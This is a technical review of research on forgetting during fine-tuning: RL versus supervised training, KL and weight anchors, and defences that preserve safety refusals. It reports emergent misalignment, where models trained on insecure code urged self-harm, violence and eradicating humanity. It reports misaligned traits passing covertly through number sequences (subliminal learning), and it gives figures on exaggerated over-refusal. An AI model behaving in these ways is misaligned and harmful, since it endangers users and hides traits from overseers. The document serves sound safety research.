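Shenfeld and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning forgets less because it tends to find solutions to the new task that are close to the original model. To test this, they worked out which correct labels would change the small network's outputs least. Suppose the original network gives each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2% when it sees a 4. The closest distribution that is always correct gives each even digit 20%, at a reverse KL of 0.11 nats. Always answering 0 is equally correct but has a reverse KL of 1.71 nats.

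Supervised fine-tuning on these "oracle" labels led to less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a network already trained by reinforcement learning matched that network's results. In the toy problem, the learned distribution therefore mattered more than the training algorithm.

Experiments on the chemistry questions tested which part of reinforcement learning produces the small KL. A model trained with a simplified version, which used only the model's own correct samples, forgot about as little as one trained with the full algorithm. A model trained on fixed examples of right and wrong answers forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. The small KL and reduced forgetting therefore came from on-policy sampling rather than from learning from mistakes.

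Their theorem explains why it might. For rewards of 1 and 0, they split each training step into two parts. The first removes the incorrect answers from the model's current distribution and rescales the rest, which gives the always-correct distribution with the smallest reverse KL from the current model. The second fits the model to that distribution. Repeating the two parts leads to the correct policy with the smallest reverse KL from the starting model. The RLHF optimum approaches the same policy as β shrinks to zero, so in theory reinforcement learning with no KL term reaches the same result as training with a vanishingly weak one.

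The proof needs strong assumptions. The policies that the model can represent must form a convex family, according to the main statement, or an exponential family, according to the detailed proof. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks do not generally satisfy this condition. The family must also contain a perfectly correct policy. Finally, each step must fit the rescaled distribution completely, or with errors that add up to a finite total, whereas ordinary training takes a small step towards it and then samples again.

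Even in a very simple model, small gradient steps can lead to a different solution from the theorem's. Suppose a model gives one correct answer 20% of the time, another 10%, and a single wrong answer 70%, and that training adjusts one logit for each. The theorem's solution keeps the two-to-one ratio between the correct answers. Plain gradient steps raise the logit of the more common one faster, because the model samples it more often. By the time the model is right 99% of the time, that answer makes up 93% of its correct answers, up from 67%. The reverse KL is then 1.35 nats, not far above the minimum of 1.14 for that accuracy. Imitating a teacher's answer that the model would have produced once in 10,000 attempts would raise it to 9.2 nats. On-policy training therefore anchors the model more than imitation does, but loosely enough that the model can still lose a less common habit.

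### What happened when researchers removed the KL term

Two other groups compared reinforcement learning with and without an explicit KL term. In *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took a seven-billion-weight model that answers questions about images and trained it on seven tasks in sequence. They used GRPO with β set to 0.01 or 0, then tested the model's general abilities. POPE, in the last two rows, measures whether a model reports objects that are not in the image, and a higher score means fewer such errors.

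| Test | Original model | Supervised | GRPO with KL | GRPO without KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the seven tasks | 49.5 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 59.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, reasoning first | 47.5 | 30.6 | 48.3 | 45.2 |
| POPE, reasoning first | 86.6 | 81.4 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| POPE, answering directly | 82.2 | 81.5 | 84.0 | 87.6 |

Removing the KL term made almost no difference to the seven tasks, so Lai and colleagues conclude that it is not the main protection against forgetting them. But training without it became unstable on the last three tasks, and they had to restart it several times from earlier checkpoints. The final model trained without the KL term also invented objects much more often, but only when it reasoned before answering. Of the abilities they tested, avoiding invented objects is the closest to a disposition, and the KL term affected it most. This result comes from a single sequence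 of training.

The gap between supervised and reinforcement learning is also less clear than it looks from the averages. The supervised runs used ten times the learning rate, which by itself tends to increase forgetting. They also learned one medical task far better, scoring 62.2% compared with 41.3% for GRPO.

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran a broader comparison, with Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion weights. They trained each model on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, and tested it on the other tasks, additional mathematics and two safety datasets. Supervised training on general knowledge raised the largest Llama model's score there by 11.1 points but lowered its average on the other tests by 38.5. GRPO raised the general knowledge score by 14.6 points without lowering that average. Removing the KL penalty, by setting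 β to 0 instead of 0.05, gave a similar trade-off between learning and forgetting in every case except the Llama models trained on instruction following.

Both groups found that reinforcement learning retains most tested abilities without a KL term, but they explain this differently. Lai and colleagues point out that GRPO makes no update on questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, because all the sampled answers earn the same reward. Supervised fine-tuning keeps training the model towards the given answer on those questions. They describe this account as empirically motivated rather than proven, and some results count against it. Chen and colleagues found that models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm without GRPO's comparison between samples, forgot about as little as those trained with GRPO, though they learned less. When Lai and colleagues filtered out questions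 that the model could not answer, forgetting rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points, although according to their theory those questions are useless or harmful.

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the KL between the trained model and the new training target (not the reference model). Supervised fine-tuning minimises forward KL, and reinforcement learning minimises reverse KL. The researchers simulated a model as one or two bell curves and gave the target an "old" and a "new" peak. When the model had one curve, forward KL lost slightly less of the old peak. When it had two, reverse KL moved the second curve to the new peak and left the first almost untouched, while forward KL took probability away from the old peak. Reverse KL also caused forgetting if the new peak was far enough away.

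However, the simulation changes the target as well as the direction of the KL. Its supervised version is trained only on data from the new peak, while the target of its reinforcement learning version includes both peaks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that in such a model, fitting new data alone by forward KL drives the old peak's share to zero. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) notes that such comparisons depend on the targets as well as the objectives. The choice of target also explains how forward KL can preserve old abilities when its samples come from the old model, as in the CoKL experiments.

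One of Chen and colleagues' experiments complicates the lesson of the oracle labels, because a model forgot a lot even though its training target was close to the initial model. They sampled answers from the initial model, kept the correct ones and trained on those. By Shenfeld and colleagues' own argument, these answers come from the always-correct distribution closest to the initial model, so training on them should cause little forgetting. But after training on general knowledge this way, the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks, and its KL from the initial model was nearly ten times that of the model trained with GRPO. Repeated training on a few fixed samples probably made the model memorise them, which moved it further from the initial model than matching their distribution would have. Generating new answers at the start of each pass largely prevented the problem.

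### Later tests of the KL rule

Chen and colleagues also tested whether forward KL predicts forgetting. Across their small models, tasks and methods, the correlation was 0.52, so a linear fit explains about 27% of the variation. Forward KL was a good way to tell reinforcement learning from supervised fine-tuning, but ranking the two supervised methods by it often gave the wrong order. KL values were also not comparable across tasks. A Llama model trained on the arithmetic puzzle with GRPO reached a KL of 70.6 and forgot nothing, while a Qwen model fine-tuned on its own initial answers to general-knowledge questions lost 14 points at a KL of 3.

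The rule did even worse in *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026). They taught models facts from news-style or biomedical documents and compared KL on those documents with declines in instruction following and mathematics. The correlation ranged from −0.55 to 0.54 across eight combinations of model, documents and test, and was negative in three. Each correlation came from only a handful of fine-tuning methods, so the individual figures are imprecise, but they do not support a general law.

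On-policy training does not always prevent forgetting either. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested a method in which a model generates answers and then learns, token by token, from a copy of itself that has seen extra feedback. They trained the model on mathematics, science, tool use and coding in turn. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 33% to 56% after the first stage but fell to 34% by the last, and a version in which the teacher copy kept changing collapsed entirely. GRPO learned less at first but finished above the original model in every category. Both methods sampled from the current model, so the difference must lie in how they used the samples. The self-teaching method moved both the weights and the responses further than GRPO did, so the result does not show which distance is more closely related to forgetting.

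Supervised fine-tuning can also do better than the earlier comparisons suggest if the teacher resembles the student. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Gemma model, and forgetting was much broader in the Gemma model. The Qwen student beat the models trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science outside its training.

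### From predicting forgetting to preventing it

Even if KL reliably predicts forgetting, it may make a poor penalty. A full KL penalty discourages useful change as well as unnecessary drift, a problem CoKL is meant to avoid. Any KL penalty also pushes KL down specifically on the anchor inputs, which can make KL on those inputs a weaker predictor of forgetting elsewhere.

Conversely, weight distance can be a useful penalty even if it predicts forgetting poorly. When nothing restrains a network, much of its weight movement may be harmless, so the total distance is only weakly related to forgetting. A plain L2 anchor restrains the harmful movement along with the rest, and it worked well on pretrained image classifiers. Shenfeld and colleagues did not train any models with a weight anchor, so their ranking does not test whether one reduces forgetting.

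Padmanabhan and colleagues did compare an output anchor with a restraint on the weights. The anchor was a KL penalty with β at 0.1, and the restraint was LoRA. These are the results with the news documents:

| Model | Instruction following: before | No restraint | KL penalty | LoRA | New facts: no restraint | KL penalty | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 75.9 | 40.9 | 40.1 | 35.6 |
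| Llama-3.1-8B | 85.3 | 68.1 | 64.9 | 80.8 | 35.1 | 33.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 72.7 | 64.4 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 44.6 | 37.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5 | 75.5 | 77.8 | 88.0 | 35.4 | 30.8 | 29.9 |

LoRA preserved instruction following better than the KL penalty in three of the four models, usually while learning fewer new facts. With the biomedical documents, neither method was consistently better. Padmanabhan and colleagues tried only one strength of KL penalty, and for Qwen2.5-7B, lowering the learning rate without restraining weights or outputs gave about the same balance of learning and retention as LoRA. The comparison therefore does not establish that restraining weights is better, but it does show that adding a KL penalty to supervised training does not reproduce the retention seen with reinforcement learning.

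Almost all the forgetting measured in these experiments is a fall in benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues included safety tests but averaged them with the other benchmarks in their main results. They also measured how often a judge preferred the model's replies to GPT-4's in open-ended chat. For the largest Llama model, the rate was 41.6% before training on the arithmetic puzzle, 0% after supervised fine-tuning on it, and 42.0% after reinforcement learning. The advantage of on-policy training therefore extends to ordinary conversation, though particular habits could still change without affecting the preference rate.

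A model can also keep more of its old skill while its outputs move further from the original's. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 3B on science questions and measured its KL from the original model on unrelated tests. The version trained by reinforcement learning kept more of its old skill than the supervised version and shared more of the original's important attention heads (68% compared with 52%), but its outputs had moved further from the original's. The researchers studied only one model and applied reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning, so the two versions were not independent alternatives. Someone who wanted to preserve the original's answers, and not just its accuracy, could reasonably conclude from the KL that the supervised version had changed less.

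## Experiments on safety behaviour under further training

Some AI companies let customers fine-tune their models through an online service. The customer supplies the examples and the company runs the training, so the company needs the model to learn the customer's task without losing its safety behaviour. Experiments on this problem count how often the fine-tuned model gives harmful answers.

### Emergent misalignment

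Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code, and it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues and colleagues recount that it told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated eradicating humanity. They use the term only for new misbehaviour that falls outside the subject of the training and that a loss of capability does not explain. A model trained on bad medical advice does not meet this definition merely by giving more bad medical advice.

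The misbehaviour spreads unevenly. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded models' activations before fine-tuning, for the training examples and for 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Prompts whose activations lay closer to the average training example drew more harmful answers after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because Li and colleagues averaged harmfulness over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Misalignment also depended on format, falling by about half on average when they rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content.

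This sensitivity makes defences hard to judge. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples initially seemed to reverse the misalignment almost immediately, but that this apparent reversal came largely from a difference in response lengths between the datasets. Domingues and colleagues add that measured rates depend on the choice of questions, judge and cut-off, and that two models with the same overall rate can misbehave in different ways.

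### Output anchors against emergent misalignment

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, compared several defences that a company could apply during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,400 examples from one of four datasets, containing either insecure code or subtly harmful answers to legal, medical or security questions. They measured broad misalignment with eight general questions, each asked in three formats, and narrow misalignment with 30 unseen questions on the training subject. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers.

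They tested these defences:

- A KL penalty between the outputs of the trained and original models on the training examples.
- LDIFS, the feature anchor from the CLIP experiments, on the same examples.
- Persona-vector steering, which adds a direction associated with "evil" answers to the model's activations during training. The weights then have less need to change in that direction.
- Inoculation prompting, which instructs the model during training to be an evil assistant, so that the bad answers fit the instruction.
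- Mixing in ordinary instruction-following examples, equal to 5% of the training data. One version selected examples to which deliberately misaligned models gave much lower probability than the original model did, and left out refusals.

They wanted a defence that would prevent broad misalignment but still let the model learn the narrow behaviour, since a company's customers may have unusual but fairly harmless tasks. The table includes three strengths of the KL penalty and gives percentages of answers, averaged over the four datasets.

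| Defence | Broad misalignment | Narrow misalignment | Incoherent general answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| None | 18.8 | 35.7 | 18.1 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.03 | 10.7 | 34.4 | 3.7 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 19.2 | 1.3 |
| KL penalty, λ = 0.3 | 0.04 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| LDIFS | 18.8 | 36.0 | 17.8 |
| Persona vector | 0.8 | 22.8 | 4.1 |
| Inoculation prompt | 11.5 | 34.6 | 14.0 |
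| Random examples mixed in | 2.2 | 35.5 | 18.5 |
| Selected examples mixed in | 1.0 | 36.3 | 13.4 |
| Original model's own answers mixed in | 2.4 | 37.2 | 12.9 |

Kaczér and colleagues chose λ = 0.1 for their main comparison. At that setting, the KL penalty removed more than 90% of the broad misalignment but also nearly half of the narrow behaviour. At λ = 0.03, the model learned the narrow behaviour almost fully, but more than half of the broad misalignment remained. Insecure code was an exception, because the weaker penalty cut broad misalignment from 4.0% to 0.5% and kept 97% of the narrow behaviour. The trade-off therefore depends on the dataset as well as the method.

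The KL penalty interferes with narrow learning because it compares the models on the training examples, where the customer wants the outputs to change. Mixed-in examples avoid this conflict because they use other prompts. In the version in the table's last row, the original model answered randomly chosen general prompts, and the new model trained on those answers. This is an output anchor because the answers come from the original model, although Kaczér and colleagues class it as a way of adding data. It cut broad misalignment by 87% without reducing the narrow behaviour. With ten times as many of these answers, broad misalignment fell to 0.5% and the narrow behaviour still didn't decline. An output anchor can evidently prevent broad misalignment and still permit the narrow behaviour if its inputs come from outside the new task.

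Kaczér and colleagues judged that selected examples gave the best overall balance. Their advantage was less clear in Qwen2.5-32B, where broad misalignment was 30.3% without a defence, 4.5% with selected examples and 2.8% with the KL penalty. Raising the share of selected examples from 5% to 50% reduced misalignment to 0.3%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

Kaczér and colleagues also checked whether the defences kept the model from learning harmless tasks. They built OpSwap, a set of arithmetic problems with redefined symbols. In one version, "+" means multiply and "×" means add, so 4 + 2 is 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 0% or 1% to between 30% and 38%. With the KL penalty at 0.1, accuracy stayed at 0% or 1%. The other defences they tried on OpSwap didn't prevent the model from learning it.

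The original model also scored zero on questions in Faroese, but the KL penalty did no harm there. Fine-tuning reached 44.6% with the penalty and 41.6% without it. The difference from OpSwap may lie in how much probability the original model gives to other answers. A Faroese answer is an extract from a passage in the prompt, so the original model might already give it a fairly high probability, whereas OpSwap requires answers that contradict ordinary arithmetic. In reinforcement learning on school mathematics, a model with three billion weights reached 90.7% without a penalty, 87.7% with β at 0.1 and 61.3% with β at 1, below the 66.3% it scored before training.

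LDIFS had almost no effect on either kind of misalignment, but this is weak evidence against feature anchors because the penalty was probably too small to restrain the model at any of the settings tested. The results hardly changed as the penalty's strength rose from 0.01 to 1, and the model learned the narrow behaviour as fully as it did with no defence.

### Could a weight anchor favour broad misalignment?

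Kaczér and colleagues didn't test a weight anchor, but work they describe by Soligo and colleagues (2026) suggests a possible problem with one. According to their summary, becoming broadly misaligned requires a smaller change in a model's weights than becoming narrowly misaligned, and the broad solution is more stable. Soligo and colleagues found that a KL penalty suppressed the broad misalignment, but that it spread again after a little further training without the penalty.

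In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) offer some independent support. They varied the learning schedule to look for alternative solutions to the same narrow task. None of their strong runs combined better broad alignment with a similar or lower training loss. A narrow solution that these schedules did not reach could still exist.

If the broad solution is closer to the original weights, a penalty on weight movement might steer training towards it. None of these groups tested this inference, but a small example shows when it would hold. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, which both start at 0, and its tendency to give bad advice is 2a + b on medical questions and 2a on all others. The training loss is ½(1 − 2a − b)², so training pushes the medical tendency to 1.

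The narrow solution is a = 0 and b = 1, with a squared movement of 1. Ordinary training ends at a = 0.4 and b = 0.2, with a squared movement of 0.2, because changing the shared weight lowers the loss faster. The resulting model gives bad advice on everything. The table shows the results for different anchors, each with a strength of 1. The output anchors penalise half the squared change in the tendency.

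| Anchor | Tendency on medical questions | Tendency on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Plain L2 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Output anchor on medical questions | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Output anchor on other questions | 1.00 | 0 |
| Output anchor on other questions, plus plain L2 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

The plain L2 anchor reduces both tendencies in the same proportion. It doesn't make the model broader for a given amount of narrow learning, because ordinary training already finds the nearest solution. But it does interfere with the output anchor on other questions. That output anchor produces a perfectly narrow model when used alone, which requires a large change in b, and the L2 penalty pushes some of that change back into the shared weight. Combining the two could therefore cause more broad misalignment than using the output anchor alone.

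EWC could avoid this problem with a suitable sample of inputs. If it measures importance on general questions, a gets a high Fisher value and b gets zero, so EWC also reaches the narrow solution in this example. If it uses medical questions, both weights get positive values and EWC can't completely separate the two behaviours. Choosing the questions may be difficult in a real model, because Li and colleagues found that the activations behind misalignment differ between datasets. When they took the direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, the second model became more misaligned.

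In the example, an output anchor on the training subject reduces both tendencies equally, while in the experiments Kaczér and colleagues' KL penalty removed much more of the broad misalignment than of the misalignment in medical answers. The scoring may explain some of this difference. An answer counts as misaligned only if its alignment score falls below 30 out of 100, so an equal shift in both tendencies could move most of the general answers above the cut-off while many medical answers stay below it.

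### Direct comparisons of refusal

Two groups compared EWC with anchors on outputs or features under the same conditions. They fine-tuned models on ordinary tasks and then measured attack success, the percentage of harmful requests (such as those in the AdvBench collection) to which the model gives a harmful response.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained three models on general instructions, mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension in turn. They used LoRA for every method. Their own method leaves out training examples with unusually large gradients and adds no anchor. The table gives attack success averaged over the stages of training and three random seeds. HarmBench, which includes a wider range of attacks, has a separate column.

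| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 | 27.8 |
| KL penalty | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 | 27.7 |
| EWC | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 | 31.0 |
| Filtered examples | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 | 5.0 |

EWC did better than the KL penalty on AdvBench in all three models, while the KL penalty did better on HarmBench. Bach and colleagues write that EWC made Llama less safe on AdvBench, but their figures show a small improvement. Only Qwen2.5 showed a large gain for EWC, and the scores varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 22 points for the KL penalty and 12 for EWC.

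The models learned the new tasks about equally well with either anchor, so EWC's better result on AdvBench wasn't simply due to preventing learning. However, most results with the KL penalty were so close to those of ordinary fine-tuning that the penalty may have been too weak to have much effect. A stronger one might have changed the ranking.

In a separate experiment, Bach and colleagues fine-tuned two models on different selections of 3,000 general instructions. Within each model, the selections that led to higher attack success also moved the outputs further in KL from the original model's. For Qwen2.5, examples with large gradients gave an attack success of 18.4% at a KL of 0.25, while those with moderate gradients gave 5.8% at a KL of 0.17. The relationship didn't hold between models, since Llama reached 15.1% at a KL of only 0.14.

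Bach and colleagues also cite a finding that could favour weight anchors. When researchers move an aligned model's weights in random directions, its safety holds up to a point and then suddenly collapses. A weight anchor strong enough to keep the model short of that point would preserve its refusals. But fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, and in a harmful direction safety could collapse after a much smaller change.

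Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, found a much larger gap, this time against EWC. They first trained LLaMA2-7B on 10,000 prompts, half harmful and half only harmful-looking, to make it refuse only the harmful ones. They then fine-tuned it on mathematics, classifying film reviews, or programming. Their version of LwF matches the last hidden states on the new task's examples, so it is a feature anchor. Dark experience replay (DER) is an output anchor that penalises squared changes in the logits on stored safety prompts. Refresh Learning replays stored prompts with their correct responses and adds a step that unlearns some information. Each cell below gives attack success, then the score on the new task, both in percent.

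| Method | Mathematics | Film reviews | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Feature anchor | 2.7 / 20.4 | 2.1 / 94.5 | 4.3 / 18.9 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 / 22.0 | 0.2 / 87.3 | 0.0 / 20.1 |

DER kept attack success below 1% on all three tasks with little loss in learning. EWC left the model unsafe after training on mathematics and cut its programming score by more than half. The EWC penalty may have been too weak for mathematics and too strong for programming.

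Much of DER's advantage over EWC probably comes from its direct access to relevant prompts. DER had access to 250 to 500 safety prompts throughout training, and Refresh Learning, which used such prompts without matching the old model's outputs, was just as safe. The advantage therefore doesn't show that anchoring outputs is better in general. The feature anchor is a closer comparison because it used no stored safety prompts. It preserved safety well but reduced the mathematics score more than EWC did.

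Alssum and colleagues then made the problem harder by replacing 10% of the training data with harmful requests and compliant answers. They didn't test EWC on this mixture, but they did include two published defences that act on the weights. After training, Safe LoRA, by Hsu and colleagues, projects each LoRA correction onto a direction derived from alignment. Lisa, by Huang and colleagues, alternates between training on safety data and on the customer's data, and its proximal term penalises squared movement from the weights at the last switch. This term is a plain L2 anchor whose reference is reset at each switch.

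| Method | Mathematics: attack success | Film reviews: attack success | Programming: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 76.7 | 78.3 | 86.9 |
| Safe LoRA | 24.4 | 72.4 | 35.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 6.6 | 1.2 |
| DER | 2.3 | 5.9 | 1.7 |
| Feature anchor | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |

Lisa and DER worked about equally well. Both train on safety prompts, so Lisa's success can't be credited to its weight penalty alone. The feature anchor's attack rates are identical with and without harmful data on all three tasks, which suggests a copying error in one of the tables. In a further test on mathematics, raising the harmful share of the data to 20% increased attack success to 55.6% for the feature anchor, but only to 3.5% for DER and 3.9% for Lisa.

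A low attack rate can also come from refusing too much. On harmless requests that look dangerous, the model trained on the mathematics mixture refused 1.3% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.0% with the feature anchor, 14.4% with DER and 18.0% with Lisa. Alssum and colleagues treat the higher rates as exaggerated safety. Their comparison leaves out the refusal rate of the safety-trained model before fine-tuning, which is needed to tell whether DER increased the model's original tendency to refuse or preserved it. If that model already refused 14% of these requests, DER preserved its behaviour, as an anchor should.

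### Anchors designed for safety

General anchors restrain changes in writing style and changes in whether the model refuses in much the same way. Several newer methods try to restrain only the changes that affect safety.

*AlignGuard-LoRA* (2025) does this with the weights. It splits a LoRA update into a part that affects alignment and a part for the new task, and adds a Fisher-weighted penalty to the alignment part:

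λ · ‖F^½ ΔW‖²

Here ΔW is the alignment part of the update. The formula has the same structure as EWC's but applies to fewer directions, so it should leave more freedom to learn. But because it uses the empirical Fisher, it may, like EWC, protect the model's most confident refusals only weakly.

*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) uses the word "Fisher" for a penalty that anchors features rather than weights. The paper studies guard models, which screen requests and responses for other AI systems. The penalty compares the activations of the original and fine-tuned models on safe data, along directions chosen for their relevance to safety. It weights each direction by the average squared activation along it. That average measures how active a direction is, not how much the outputs would change if the model's weights moved, so the penalty could give little weight to a direction that decides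 whether the guard blocks a request.

Qi and colleagues argued in 2024 that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens a model writes, and proposed an output anchor that is strongest on those tokens. Averaging the KL divergence over all tokens can hide a change at the start of a response. Suppose fine-tuning lowers the probability that a response opens with a refusal from 99% to 50%, but leaves the probabilities of all later tokens unchanged given the same opening. The forward KL at the first token is 0.64 nats, but averaged over a response of 200 tokens it is only 0.003 nats.

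*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by vocabulary instead of position. It identifies a small set associated with safety and applies a weighted KL penalty to their probabilities at every point in the answer. Other tokens have little or no influence on the penalty, so the model can learn the new task's vocabulary freely. But a model could learn to comply in words outside the chosen set, and the penalty would increase only if this changed the chosen tokens' probabilities relative to one another.

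*Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) varies the strength of the KL penalty over time. A separate model, the safety critic, rates the harmfulness of the training from 0 to 1, and the penalty rises with the score, within fixed limits. The model can learn almost freely from harmless examples. This could reduce the interference that Kaczér and colleagues saw with OpSwap, since a critic should give arithmetic with redefined symbols a low score. The method would protect less against harm from examples that look innocent. In Alssum and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning on school mathematics raised attack success to 66%, and a critic that judged each example by its content would have kept the penalty low throughout.

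## Behaviour on inputs the penalty never sees

An output anchor compares two models on a limited set of inputs, but a disposition affects behaviour on many others. In the linear example, agreement on the anchor inputs did nothing to protect the model's response to distressed users, whereas in CLIP, agreement on satellite pictures preserved some ability to recognise cars. Distillation experiments test most directly whether agreement carries over to other inputs, because they train a student model to match a teacher on one set of inputs and then examine the student on another.

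### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described an effect that they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment in four steps:

1. Instruct a teacher model to love cats, for example, and have it continue sequences of random three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any response that contains anything except numbers and separators.
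3. Fine-tune a student, which is a copy of the same model without the instruction, on 10,000 of the remaining responses.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student often names cats far more than before, although it trained only on numbers. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect also appeared in the original experiments when code or written reasoning replaced the numbers, and when teachers had acquired the preference through fine-tuning. Misaligned behaviour passed to students in the same way. The effect was strong in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and less consistent in open ones. It mostly did not appear when the teacher and student came from different starting models.

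Cloud and colleagues also produced the effect in a small image classifier, and *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) repeated this version 100 times. The teacher and student start with the same random weights. Each has ten outputs for the digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits using the first ten outputs. The student then learns to match the teacher's spare outputs on images of random noise. The student never trains on digit images or labels, but it classified 55% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

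### The theorem for a single step

Cloud and colleagues explain the effect with a theorem about one small step of gradient descent. Suppose that both models start at the same weights and that the teacher then moves by a small amount Δ. Let J be the matrix of slopes that gives the change in the matched outputs for a small change in each weight. As Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set out the argument, the outputs of the teacher and student now differ by approximately JΔ. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, with learning rate η, its weights change by

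student's step ≈ η · JᵀJ Δ

Multiplying this by the teacher's movement gives

Δᵀ(student's step) ≈ η · ‖JΔ‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the student moves towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the inputs. If the teacher took a gradient step on some loss, such as its error on digits, then to first order the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. When KL measures the difference, the Fisher matrix replaces JᵀJ.

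The result assumes that the models share their starting weights, that both move only slightly, and that the student uses plain gradient descent. Adam rescales the step for each weight, which can break the guarantee. The teacher's movement must also change the matched outputs, because otherwise JΔ is zero and the student learns nothing.

Real distillation takes many steps, each from different weights. Kitkana and Arora found that the gradient for matching the spare outputs also pointed towards lower error on digits on 78% of steps, although the two gradients were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075. When they removed the component the two gradients shared from the updates, the student matched the spare outputs just as well but classified only 10% of the digits correctly. Two students can imitate a teacher equally closely on the matched inputs and behave quite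 differently on others.

In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) extend the single-step analysis to several steps and find that part of the helpful alignment persists, but that the changing weights and interactions between examples break the single-step guarantee. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, the student improved as the teacher moved further from their shared starting point, then worsened once the teacher had moved too far for the approximation to hold.

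### When traits fail to transfer

A shared starting model greatly strengthens the effect but is not necessary. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained small language models on filtered number sequences from teachers that differed from them in initial weights, pretraining data or design. They looked for students that were more likely to name the animal their teacher was biased towards than any of the control students, which had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

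| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among those students (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and data | 37% | 2.5 |
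| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

The percentages depend on which training settings the researchers tried, and the medians leave out the students that failed to beat every control. Even so, two Pythia models with the same initial weights transferred traits far more weakly if they had seen their pretraining data in a different order. Sharing the finished pretrained model therefore matters more than sharing the random initial weights. An anchored model and its reference normally share a pretrained model, since the reference is an earlier copy of the anchored model.

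Studies disagree about how the student must be trained for transfer to occur. Blank and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, found no transfer when the student could change all its weights instead of a LoRA correction. Nief and colleagues also found that preferences for cats transferred best at LoRA rank 8 and preferences for eagles at rank 64. But Tang and colleagues obtained transfer while training all the weights of a 160-million-weight Pythia model. They obtained it even with plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had found ineffective, though this required a much higher learning rate than Adam did. A developer who trains all the weights of a larger model cannot count on the same transfer.

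Some traits also transfer better than others. Blank and colleagues found that the instruction to love an animal acts largely like a steering vector, a fixed direction added to the model's activations, and that the student learns a similar direction. For four of the 16 animals they tested on Qwen2.5-7B, adding the vector never made the model name the animal, and none of those preferences passed to the student. This suggests that a broad tendency that one direction can represent would transfer more easily than an intricate habit, such as giving a warning only under particular conditions.

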